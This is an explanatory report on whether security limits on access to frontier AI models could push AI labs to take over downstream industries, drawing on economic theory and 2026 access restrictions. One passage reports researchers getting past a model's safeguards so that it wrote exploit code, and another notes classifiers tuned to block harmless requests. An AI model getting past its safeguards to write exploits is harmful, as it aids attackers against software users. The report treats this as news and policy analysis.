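# Would limiting outside access to AI models push AI labs to take over whole industries?

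## How AI labs sell their models, and why access limits might change that

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, known as AI labs, train these models and sell access to them. At the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together held almost 90% of the $37 billion market for sales to businesses, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures cited in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). Many of the buyers are software firms whose products for lawyers, programmers or accountants run on a lab's model.

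Since April 2026, the labs have kept some of their strongest models from most of these buyers on security grounds. This has raised the worry that a lab that can't freely sell its best model might instead use it to compete in industries it used to supply, such as law or drug discovery.

### What a lab has to sell

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to determine which token to produce next. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own computers, or alter it, without getting the lab's permission or paying it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to refuse questions about acquiring chemical weapons, where someone who modifies the model could override that training. Some labs, many of them Chinese,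 publish their weights anyway. The leading American labs mostly keep theirs private and sell use of the model.

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj describe the AI industry as a stack, with chips at the bottom, followed by data, models and the applications people use. ChatGPT, for example, was an application that let people query the model GPT-4. Businesses that use a model as an input are "downstream" of it.

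API access is the most open way to sell a model without handing over the weights. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) The model stays on the lab's or a cloud provider's computers, and the customer's software sends it text. The customer decides what to build and pays by the token. In September 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). At those rates, a request with 100,000 tokens of documents and a 5,000-token reply costs $1.25.

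In a managed service, the lab runs the model and delivers finished work or products, while the customer keeps running its own business. For example, a law firm might send the lab a contract and get back a marked-up version. The firm would have no say over which model the lab uses or how the lab prompts it, but would still advise and bill its client.

Labs also sell products under their own names to people who would otherwise buy from their API customers. The best-known example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Whether such a product is a managed service or a competitor depends on the business of the company 
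affected. A bank whose programmers use Claude Code is buying a service that doesn't compete with the bank. But Anthropic is both a supplier and a competitor to Cursor, a coding application that Brookings describes as built largely on Anthropic's models.

### One request from a law firm

A law firm that wants a first draft of a merger agreement might use Harvey, a legal-software company that rents its frontier models from other companies. Harvey has more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue and over 3,000 customers, according to a cofounder's figures reported in Ambrogi (2026), *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*. Harvey's *Subprocessor List* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among its AI providers. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Harvey drafting from court information, case law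 and the firm's own documents.

The lawyer types an instruction into Harvey and attaches the files. Harvey's software packs these into a request and sends it, encrypted, to an API endpoint. For models that Harvey reaches through Amazon's and Google's clouds, the endpoint checks that the request comes from Harvey, forwards it to a running copy of the model, and returns the result, according to Harvey's *Subprocessor Update FAQs* (2025). The lawyer corrects the draft and bills the client, who may never learn which lab's model wrote it.

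The client's documents have now passed through at least two other companies. Harvey promised in its 2025 FAQs that the cloud providers would not store the data, let anyone read it or train models on it. Anthropic still promises not to train on the data, but it now retains prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, according to its *Using Claude for Legal Work* (June 2026). Automated systems scan them, and designated staff may read what the systems flag. This applies even when customers use the models through a cloud provider. Under Anthropic's *Covered models*, eligible customers can get a temporary exemption for their internal applications and, later, an arrangement in which they hold the monitoring data themselves. OpenAI is testing a system that would send it only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires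 data logs* (2026).

Two companies set prices here. The lab sets the price per token, and under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* it can change its published rates on 30 days' notice. Harvey sets what the law firm pays. Bind Legal (2026), itself a vendor, found no public list price in September 2026, only an annual licence per seat. So Harvey sells by the year and buys on terms that can move in a month, and if the lab raises its rates Harvey eats the difference until renewal. (A customer of Harvey's size may well have negotiated something better than the published terms.)

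The lab can also cut off the service. Anthropic may end the contract without cause on 30 days' notice, and may suspend access at once if it reasonably believes that the customer "or any User" is breaking its rules. Read literally, the suspension clause means that misuse by one law firm could interrupt the service for all of Harvey's customers, and Anthropic accepts no liability for the losses. A law firm's contract is with Harvey, so the firm has nobody at the lab to complain to. Harvey's protection is that it has other suppliers and can send requests to another lab's model.

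Anthropic lets customers build products on its API but forbids them to use it "to build a competing product or service". Brookings points out that this clause could cover any application in a market that Anthropic has entered. Anthropic released legal tools in February 2026 but was still on Harvey's list that April, so it had evidently not used the clause against Harvey.

### Why a lab might limit access

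Leicht's *Cut Off* lists three security reasons for labs to sell access less freely: theft of the model weights, distillation, and misuse by customers. People often mistakenly treat these as one risk, but each arises through a different channel.

The risk of theft depends on where a model's weights are stored. API customers never receive the weights, so turning those customers away does little to prevent theft. Labs can reduce the risk by improving their own security and by choosing carefully which outside data centres may host a copy. Leicht notes that many countries have hardly begun to secure their data centres.

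Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires outputs in bulk, and the API is the natural way to get them. Leicht cites reports that developers six to nine months behind the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek, owe part of their success to distillation. The commercial motive for limiting access is as clear as the security one, because a lab whose rivals can copy a model within six months has only those six months to recover the model's cost.

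Misuse occurs when a customer, or a customer's customer, uses the model to carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. It can happen wherever outsiders write the instructions, including in the lab's own chatbot.

| Who runs the model, and for whom | Theft of weights | Distillation | Misuse by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, on their own copy | They already hold the file | No practical limit on outputs | The lab cannot see it or stop it |
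| The lab or a cloud, for API customers | Risk at each hosting site | The main route | The lab can monitor and suspend |
| The lab, as a managed service | Risk at each hosting site | Fewer outputs, in finished form | Narrower, since the lab controls the prompts |
| The lab, for itself only | Risk remains at the lab | No customer outputs to copy | No customers; staff could still misuse it |

Distillation and customer misuse give a lab some reason to move down the table, from the API towards managed services or keeping the model in-house. Theft gives it much less reason to do so, because someone could still steal the model file even if the lab gave no outsiders access.

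Scarce computing power also gives labs a reason to limit access. Every extra token takes chip time, so Leicht expects labs to ration their strongest models even where security is not a concern.

### From a limit to a takeover

A firm that makes something useful can sell it to other businesses or use it in a business of its own. A flour mill, for example, can sell flour to bakers or bake bread itself. Economists call the second option vertical integration, in which one firm owns two successive stages of production. The baker has a matching choice between milling flour and buying it, called the make-or-buy decision. Economists use the theory of the firm to study when combining the two stages is profitable. Like the mill, an AI lab can sell model access to Harvey and the law firms or do legal work itself.

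The worry about access limits is a claim that they tilt this choice towards integration. As a chain it runs:

1. The limit makes it harder for the lab to sell its best model.
2. The model keeps its value inside the lab, because the limit binds outsiders and leaves the lab's own use alone.
3. The lab therefore uses the model to compete in the businesses it used to supply.

Leicht argues for the first part of this chain, and Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues for the last. Big Technology says a lab with a long lead should sell its model at a high markup, while labs that are roughly tied should sell products built on their models. A lab with a narrow lead could more aggressively withhold its best model and use it to build products that competitors limited to the previous generation cannot match. This is a business strategy unrelated to security, and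 a lab could adopt it without any access limit in force. The case that a security limit would lead to a takeover therefore depends on combining the two arguments, and the connection between them can fail in several places.

Access limits may not make models much harder to sell. When Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, it put Fable 5.1 on general sale, Axios reported. Fable 5.1 is probably good enough for a company that drafts merger agreements.

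Withholding a model may also give a lab little competitive advantage, depending on what everyone else can get. Brookings argued in March 2026 that a developer cut off by one lab could switch to an equally capable rival or to a cheap Chinese model with open weights. Leicht replies, in effect, that firms competing head to head need the best model. Whether they do is probably the main crux, and the answer surely varies by industry. The lab would also forgo some revenue, since chips that serve a lab-owned business are not serving paying customers. And limits meant to stop strangers from misusing the model might also restrict the lab's own products, because a legal tool that it sells to every law firm has some of the same problem as the API.

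Even a lab with a real advantage may not be able to compete. A law practice, for example, needs licences, clients and people who know the field. Economists call these complementary assets. Williams and colleagues think labs are unlikely to have the capacity or sector knowledge to adapt their models to many different uses. Narayanan and Kapur expect labs to move into downstream markets, but warn in *Up the Stack* that OpenAI and Anthropic will face larger incumbents there that already have distribution and customer relationships.

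The lab may also prefer to keep selling its models. Big Technology concedes that withholding the best models would probably "demolish" API revenue. According to Narayanan and Kapur, that would hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI, because in early 2026 Anthropic still earned most of its money through its API, while OpenAI earned most of its from ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has disavowed the idea. His promise carries some weight, but he made it shortly before a stock-market listing and it doesn't bind the company. A lab could keep some of the revenue and most of the control by selling a managed service. This is close to Leicht's prediction that outsiders who lose clean API access will get "fundamentally limited product layers" instead.

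Narayanan and Kapur argue that labs will move downstream with or without access limits, because selling tokens is a bad business. Several labs offer near-identical models and customers switch easily, so competition should drive the price towards the cost of running the chips. They estimate that the industry must recover $4–8 trillion of investment. Doing so over five years at a 5% net margin would take $16–32 trillion of revenue a year, and the top of that range is a quarter of world GDP. The timing of Anthropic's products fits their argument, since it launched Claude Code in February 2025 and its legal and financial tools in February 2026, before it restricted its first Mythos model that April. A lab's entry into a new market is therefore weak evidence that access limits caused the move.

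### What would count as absorbing an industry

"Taking over" covers very different things, and it helps to separate three of them.

When a lab sells a tool to an industry's existing firms, it adds a product. According to *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026), Microsoft is the fourth AI giant in five months to build for lawyers, and its version adds more than 20 legal skills to Copilot. This may be bad news for Harvey, which also sells AI tools to law firms, but the law firms keep their clients.

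A lab enters an industry when it competes for that industry's customers and wins a noticeable part of the revenue. Labs absorb the industry when firms they own or control earn most of the revenue and keep doing so.

Under that last definition, absorption can be measured by the share of an industry's annual revenue from final customers that goes to lab-owned firms. A reasonable threshold is more than half for three years running. The exact figures are a convention, but fixing them in advance prevents people from using "absorption" to mean anything from a new plug-in to the end of the legal profession.

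For coding tools, the result of the test depends on which companies count as labs. According to CB Insights figures that Brookings quotes, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor held roughly equal shares in early 2026 and together had over 70% of the market. That gives Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, a bit under a quarter, which counts as entry. If Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also counts as a lab, the labs' combined share is nearly half, and adding whatever OpenAI and Google earn from their own coding tools may bring it above half.

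They also have to define the industry. Coding tools are a small part of the software business, and a lab could make every sale of them while independent companies went on writing and selling nearly all the world's software. Similarly, a lab's share of the legal industry should be measured against what clients pay for legal work. Law firms pay for software out of that money, and a lab could collect everything they spend on it without taking over the practice of law.

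If a lab-owned firm did most of an industry's work at a tenth of the old price, its share of revenue would badly understate how much of the industry it had taken over. When prices are falling sharply, the share of work done, such as contracts drafted or cases handled, is the better measure.

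## Classify the limit: who is shut out, from what, and for how long

An access limit pushes a lab towards a takeover only if it stops the lab selling a valuable model and leaves the lab free to use it. Several of the limits that labs and the US government imposed in 2025 and 2026 fail one of those conditions, which is easy to miss in the announcements. Five questions help to sort them:

1. Whom does the limit exclude? It could be everyone outside the lab, foreigners, anyone who hasn't passed a security check, or a single company.
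2. Which channel does it close? A lab might stop selling API access but keep the model in its own app, or the reverse.
3. Which uses does it bar? Some limits cover the whole model, and others cover only certain work, such as writing cyberattacks.
4. How long does it last, and what would end it?
5. Does the lab's own commercial use escape it?

Product names can make a limit on access look stricter than it is. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted. Fable 5.2, the general-release version, is the same underlying model with safeguards added, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

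### Why the lab's own use matters most

A lab can get around a limit on outside access by moving into an industry itself only if the limit still lets the lab use the model internally. Suppose a lab has a model that drafts merger agreements far better than anything on sale, and a new rule forbids selling it to Harvey. If the rule also forbids the lab from using the model, buying a law firm gives it no advantage, because the firm's lawyers would have to work with the same older models as everyone else. If the lab may still use the model, it can give it to its own lawyers and sell legal advice to clients, who receive contracts without ever having access to the model.

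Exemptions vary in how much they let the lab do with the model. A narrow one might allow research and engineering but forbid work for paying clients, so it would help the lab's downstream businesses only indirectly. A broader one might also let the lab's staff use the model for client work. The broadest would let the lab build the model into products that customers operate themselves. Security limits are most likely to forbid this last use, since strangers could misuse the products too.

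If only a lab's own staff may use its model, the lab cannot sell law firms a drafting tool, but it could still run a law practice. A limit that is strict about products but relaxed about internal use therefore blocks the milder kind of expansion, selling tools to an industry, while allowing the more drastic kind, competing in it.

### Mythos and the vetted customers

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but made it available only to members of Project Glasswing, a trusted-access programme. In such a programme, a lab lets vetted organisations use a model, or a version of one, that it withholds from everyone else. Mythos was a general-purpose model, but Anthropic considered it so good at finding software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026).

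Glasswing began with eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defensive security work, through the ordinary API or one of three cloud platforms. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic therefore offered the model through its API but restricted who could use it and for what.

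On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need strong safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. A lab's stated conditions for ending a limit are therefore a poor guide to when the limit will end.

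Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error. The limit therefore applies to certain uses, which matters for question three. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, and it attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards. The limit would hardly affect Harvey, but it might greatly affect a firm that designs proteins or tests software for weaknesses.

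By December 2026, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, and its price had fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens. This suggests that its developer was not planning to hoard it.

One development points the other way. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests patches. In June it ran on publicly available models such as Claude Opus 4.8, and it now runs on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic exempts its own product from the limit, while a start-up with a competing scanner has to pass Anthropic's vetting before it can build on the same model. However, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest security companies, were Glasswing launch partners, so the limit probably affects small or new security firms most.

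### When the government sets the limit

The US government's first step, an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, did not restrict anyone. It told three agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The agencies also had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for labs to work with the government before a release (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The pre-release review could take up to 30 days (Associated Press, in ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026).

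The law firm Alston & Bird pointed out that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or clearance for AI models. Under the five questions, it excludes no customer and closes no channel, and a lab that takes part delays its launch by a month at most. The review concerns public release, so the lab could presumably keep using the model while it waits. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, called the order "voluntary in form" but noted how extensive a system it sets up for reviewing models before release.

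Ten days later, the government imposed a much blunter limit. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed on sale.

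This is the only case here in which a limit clearly applied inside the lab. It probably still restricted customers more than staff, because an employer knows which of its employees are American, while an API provider mostly doesn't know which of its users are. In principle, a lab could have kept a model running for its American staff even when it could no longer sell it to any American customer. A lab-owned business staffed by Americans would have had the same advantage. Nobody seems to have intended this, but a rule that is easier to follow inside a company than outside it partly works as an exemption for internal use.

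The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models and reported that many found the same vulnerabilities and that all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who reviewed an analysis of the research, also found no risk beyond those of other public models, ABC News reported.

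The models came back in stages. In mid-June the White House refused to let the other G7 countries regain access to Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. On 26 June it allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during routine coding. Even with the controls lifted, only a narrow set of American organisations had Mythos 5 on 9 July, according to Quartz (2026), and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its other partners.

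On the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners whose names it had shared with the government. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI did this at the government's request. The partners could use the model through the API and through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI gave its largest product, ChatGPT, no privileged access, and ChatGPT's users had to wait along with everyone else. OpenAI stated no limit on its own staff's use of the model.

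The wait lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's testing centre evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. Altman dealt with two cabinet secretaries and the National Cyber Director, Quartz reported. The model went on general release on 9 July. The process went further than the executive order, since officials had in effect approved a list of customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complaining that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out". OpenAI also objected to the process becoming the long-term default.

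### Google keeps Argon for itself, briefly

When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, only members of its Fairwind Program could use the model outside Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026). Fairwind, a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, had opened on 3 September and already had more than 650 members. Google said that a model this capable "requires a phased approach" and that the company was still strengthening safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that Google was also taking part in the government's voluntary review.

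In the meantime, thousands of Google employees were using Argon, and internal teams had a version without the cyber guardrails, which they used to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's data centres and to rewrite old code in a safer programming language. Google later reported that engineers using Argon in its own coding tool submitted over 35% more AI-written code changes and reversed nearly a third fewer (*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*, 2026).

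This is a generous exemption for the lab, but Google used it in businesses it already had. The closest Google came to downstream use was at Wiz, its cloud-security company, which used Argon to scan public infrastructure for dangerous flaws, free of charge. Wiz's competitors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were in Fairwind and had the model too.

Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The exclusive period had lasted 13 days, the same as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can build a law practice or a drug company in that time. A short limit can still matter if a lab repeats it with each new model, because the lab would then always be slightly ahead of its customers. But the labs' staff already use new models before release, so a 13-day limit only lengthens an existing lead.

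### Cutting off a competitor's company

Labs have also withdrawn access for reasons that have little to do with dangerous capabilities. In June 2025, Anthropic blocked Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, from its Claude models after news that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The OpenAI deal fell through, the start-up Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained access to Claude.

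OpenAI similarly moved to cut off Cursor in 2026. SpaceX, which by then owned Elon Musk's AI lab xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end Cursor's contract, proposing 12 November as the shutoff date, and would give Cursor no new models before then. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

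OpenAI's stated reason was distrust. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), it said that Musk's companies had a record of breaking contracts, that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms, and that more capable models made it more important to know how customers were using them. This reason may well be sincere, but OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes with Cursor, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex.

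IDC also noted that programmers could keep using supported OpenAI models inside Cursor if they brought their own API keys, the credentials that identify a paying customer. The same people could therefore send much the same requests to the same models. OpenAI ended Cursor's ability to buy access and resell it in its own subscription. Ending resale does little to stop a dangerous user, but it means OpenAI no longer depends on SpaceX's promises.

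| Limit | Stated reason | Who kept access | When it widened | The lab's own use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Skill at finding software flaws | About 50 vetted organisations, for defensive work | About 150 more on 2 June; Fable 5 on 9 June | Allowed; Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 for vetted users; Fable 5.2 on general release |
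| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Cybersecurity | Everyone | Does not apply | Outside the review of releases | Voluntary review of up to 30 days |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 | A way around Fable's safeguards | Americans on paper, no customers in practice | Mythos 5 partly on 26 June; Fable 5 on 1 July | Foreign staff barred | Lifted since 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026 | Government request during testing | About 20 partners | 9 July | No stated limit on staff; ChatGPT had to wait | Ended with the July release |
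| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September 2026 | Safeguards still in progress | Over 650 Fairwind members | 13 October | Allowed, without cyber guardrails | General release; Fairwind continues |
| Windsurf, June 2025 | OpenAI's planned purchase | Anthropic's other customers | July 2025, under a new owner | Unaffected | Ended |
| Cursor, 28 August 2026 | Distrust of SpaceX | OpenAI's other customers; Cursor users with their own keys | No widening announced | Unaffected | Proposed shutoff date of 12 November has passed |

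### Telling a security motive from a commercial one

The best clue to a limit's purpose is how the lab decides who gets access. Anthropic decided who could use Mythos based on what the model could do and whether the customer seemed safe. It made Google a launch partner even though Google trains models that compete with Claude. A lab trying to weaken its competitors would have started by leaving Google out. But Anthropic limited Windsurf's access to Claude because of who was about to own Windsurf. Claude was no more dangerous in Windsurf's hands than it had been a month earlier, and Windsurf's competitors could still buy it.

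Limits can also be classified by what ends them. Access to GPT-5.6 Sol widened after the government finished its tests, and access to Argon widened after Google worked on its safeguards. Windsurf regained access when its prospective owner changed. Someone judging a new limit can ask the lab to name in advance the test result or safeguard that would end it. A lab with a real security concern should be able to answer, at least roughly.

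How much a lab loses by limiting access is a weaker clue. Google was trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays, according to the Reuters report in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), so holding Argon back probably hurt the company. But a lab short of chips loses little by selling to fewer people, and describing a model as too dangerous to release is also good advertising for the lab.

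These clues are ambiguous when the dangerous use is also the competing use. Fable's restrictions on AI-research tasks, for example, apply to a use, as a security limit should. They also have a safety argument, because a model that speeds up AI research could help careless developers build dangerous systems sooner. But the customers who most need such help are other AI labs. Anthropic's commercial terms already forbid customers to build competing products, so the restrictions also protect its business. It matters whether Anthropic's own researchers work under the restrictions, because if they don't, the restrictions slow down every lab except Anthropic.

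Distillation raises the same difficulty. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The advisory gives the labs an official reason to close access channels, though it doesn't close any itself. It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

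A Chinese copy of a lab's model is both a security problem and a cheaper competitor, and no test of the lab's motives can separate the two concerns. Checking how well a measure fits the threat of copying is more useful. Identity checks on new bulk buyers fit fairly well. A cap on output volume fits less well, because it would also hurt a large legal-software company that needs outputs in bulk. Ending API sales altogether while the lab builds its own legal tools would fit badly, because it would shut out thousands of customers who had never tried to copy anything.

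Governments have mixed motives too. ABC News reported that Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in dispute when the June directive arrived, and that the Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war. According to Quartz, OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company while it waited for approval of GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't prove that politics decided either case, but it does mean that a limit can rest on something other than security even when the lab has no commercial motive for it.

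A sincere security limit can favour the lab as much as a cynical one, so even knowing the lab's motive may not settle much. Anthropic may have moved Claude Security to Mythos 5.2 purely to find more flaws, but that doesn't help a start-up that fails the vetting. The limits that remain in December 2026 mostly concern cybersecurity and biology. If access limits push labs into new industries, it is therefore more likely to happen in security software and drug discovery than in law, where firms can already buy nearly everything the best models can do.

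## Compare selling access with running the business

A limit that shuts out paying customers but leaves a lab free to use its own model would push the lab into a new industry only if running a business there earned more than either its remaining sales or selling finished work to the firms already in the industry. Economists have written about this kind of choice since the 1930s, mostly about factories, and much of their work favours selling.

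### What it costs to use a market

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Coase (1937) argued that firms exist because coordinating production through markets is costly. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate a contract, and renegotiate when its needs change. An employer avoids much of this by hiring people who agree to follow instructions within certain limits. A firm therefore tends to grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

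By this standard, API access costs very little to trade. It is usually sold at arm's length, meaning between independent firms. The lab publishes its price and standard terms, and a customer can start with a few dollars. Coase's theory predicts that labs will mostly sell access if there is no limit on it. Vetting makes selling more expensive because it takes staff time on both sides. A customer that fails vetting can't buy at all.

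Coase also explained why one big firm doesn't do everything. Managers make more mistakes as they take on more work, especially when the work is dissimilar or prices keep changing. This would be a serious problem for a company that trained models, defended lawsuits and ran clinical trials.

AI might ease it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents trained in one field may do well in others, which could lead the firms that use them into new industries. *Going Headless?* (2026) predicts nearly the opposite for companies that sell a complete AI product to one industry, such as law or accounting. Customers used to buy the whole bundle because connecting separate components was expensive. If an agent can connect them cheaply, customers will pay only for the parts that are still hard to assemble. Coase saw that the telephone also had opposing effects, since it made both managing a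 large firm and dealing with outsiders cheaper. He concluded that the effect on firm size depends on which cost falls more. It is too early to tell which that will be for AI.

An industry's age matters too. Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, argued that companies in young industries do most things themselves because nobody else knows how. They even have to solve the technical problems of using their own products because they can't wait for customers to do it. As the industry grows, specialists take over these jobs. Stigler's evidence was thin, as he admitted. Of the US manufacturing companies on a 1919 list, 13% had plants making successive products, compared with 10% on a fuller list from 1937. But if he was right, labs may make their own coding and legal tools only until companies like Cursor and Harvey get better at the job.

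### When a rule restricts sales but exempts own use

Coase noticed that governments often treat a sale between two firms differently from the same transaction inside one firm. A sales tax on flour, for example, applies when a mill sells to a baker but not when the mill bakes the bread itself. Quotas and price controls can have the same effect if they exempt firms that produce for their own use. Coase thought such rules "necessarily encourage the growth of firms", though he doubted that they were the reason firms exist. A limit on outside access to an AI model is a rule of this type if it exempts the lab's own commercial use.

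Stigler saw this happen in the United States during and just after the Second World War, when price controls and rationing led to a wave of vertical mergers. Suppose the official price of steel is $50 a ton. A mill won't make a ton that costs it $60, even for a manufacturer who values it at $80, because the manufacturer can't legally pay more than $50. If the two companies merge, they can make the ton and gain $20. Stigler said this was why steel firms started making fabricated products and radio manufacturers started making cabinets.

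An access limit also blocks sales that both sides want. The pressure to get around the limit depends on how much more the excluded customers would pay for the restricted model than for the best one they can still buy. That difference is probably small for law firms now and large for some security start-ups.

The comparison with price controls is imperfect because the wartime authorities cared what steel cost and how much each buyer got, while a security limit is about who can use the model. If a lab bought an unvetted company and gave its staff the restricted model, a regulator who had objected to those people as customers would presumably object to them as employees. Integration gets around a security limit only if the limit treats everyone on the lab's payroll as safe.

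Customers can also move into their supplier's business. Stigler's other example is a German coal cartel whose high prices and inflexible terms led steel companies to acquire their own mines. An AI company's customers could similarly respond to limits on access by training their own models. Cursor already collects data on which code changes its users prefer and trains models on it, according to *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* (Abramovitch, 2026).

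### Selling information without giving it away

A model's weights are information, which is hard to sell. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) points out that any buyer can reproduce information at little or no cost, which destroys the seller's monopoly. Without legal protection, the owner can keep a monopoly only by keeping the information for its own use. This gives labs a reason to run businesses, but the paper adds that self-use may not be worth much to the owner, who may be worse at exploiting the information than others are. For example, a lab could have an excellent legal model but no clients.

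API access avoids most of the problem because customers never see the weights. It also helps with Arrow's paradox, in which a buyer can't tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no reason to pay. A law firm can try the model to see what it's worth. At the prices quoted earlier, running 20 long contracts through Fable 5.1 would cost about $25.

Distillation recreates Arrow's problem for labs that sell access, because competitors can train their own models on the answers they buy. Running a business reveals less, but it still reveals something. Arrow observed that any productive use of information reveals some of it, and that employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. A lab-owned law firm would have to show its contracts to clients and to the lawyers on the other side. But a few thousand finished contracts would be much less useful for training a competing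 model than millions of answers to questions the competitor chose.

Competitors can learn much more from the finished product in some industries than in others. Other traders learn very little from a share purchase about the reasoning behind it. A new drug molecule is easy to copy once published, but the discoverer can patent it. Arrow's argument for self-use is therefore stronger in trading and drug discovery than in law or software.

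### Depending on one supplier

Firms also integrate because contracts leave too much unsettled. *The Vertical Integration of Production* (Williamson, 1971) describes a dilemma for a buyer and seller whose product keeps changing. They can't foresee the changes when they sign a long contract, so they haggle over each one. Short contracts are more flexible, but they discourage investments that take years to pay off. If one firm owns both stages, a manager can decide how to handle each change without negotiating.

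AI companies and their customers have an extreme version of this problem. New models appear every few months, so a five-year contract could hardly specify which one the customer will get. A software company might spend a year building a product under Anthropic's published terms, which let Anthropic end the contract on 30 days' notice.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, showed what can go wrong after such an investment. In their example, a publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day to use a printing press. The press costs its owner $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay off, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is installed, the next best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can now demand a discount of almost $2,000 a day, and the owner is better off accepting it than losing the customer.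 Economists call this hold-up, and the owner could do it too, by threatening to remove the press when the publisher has no other printer available.

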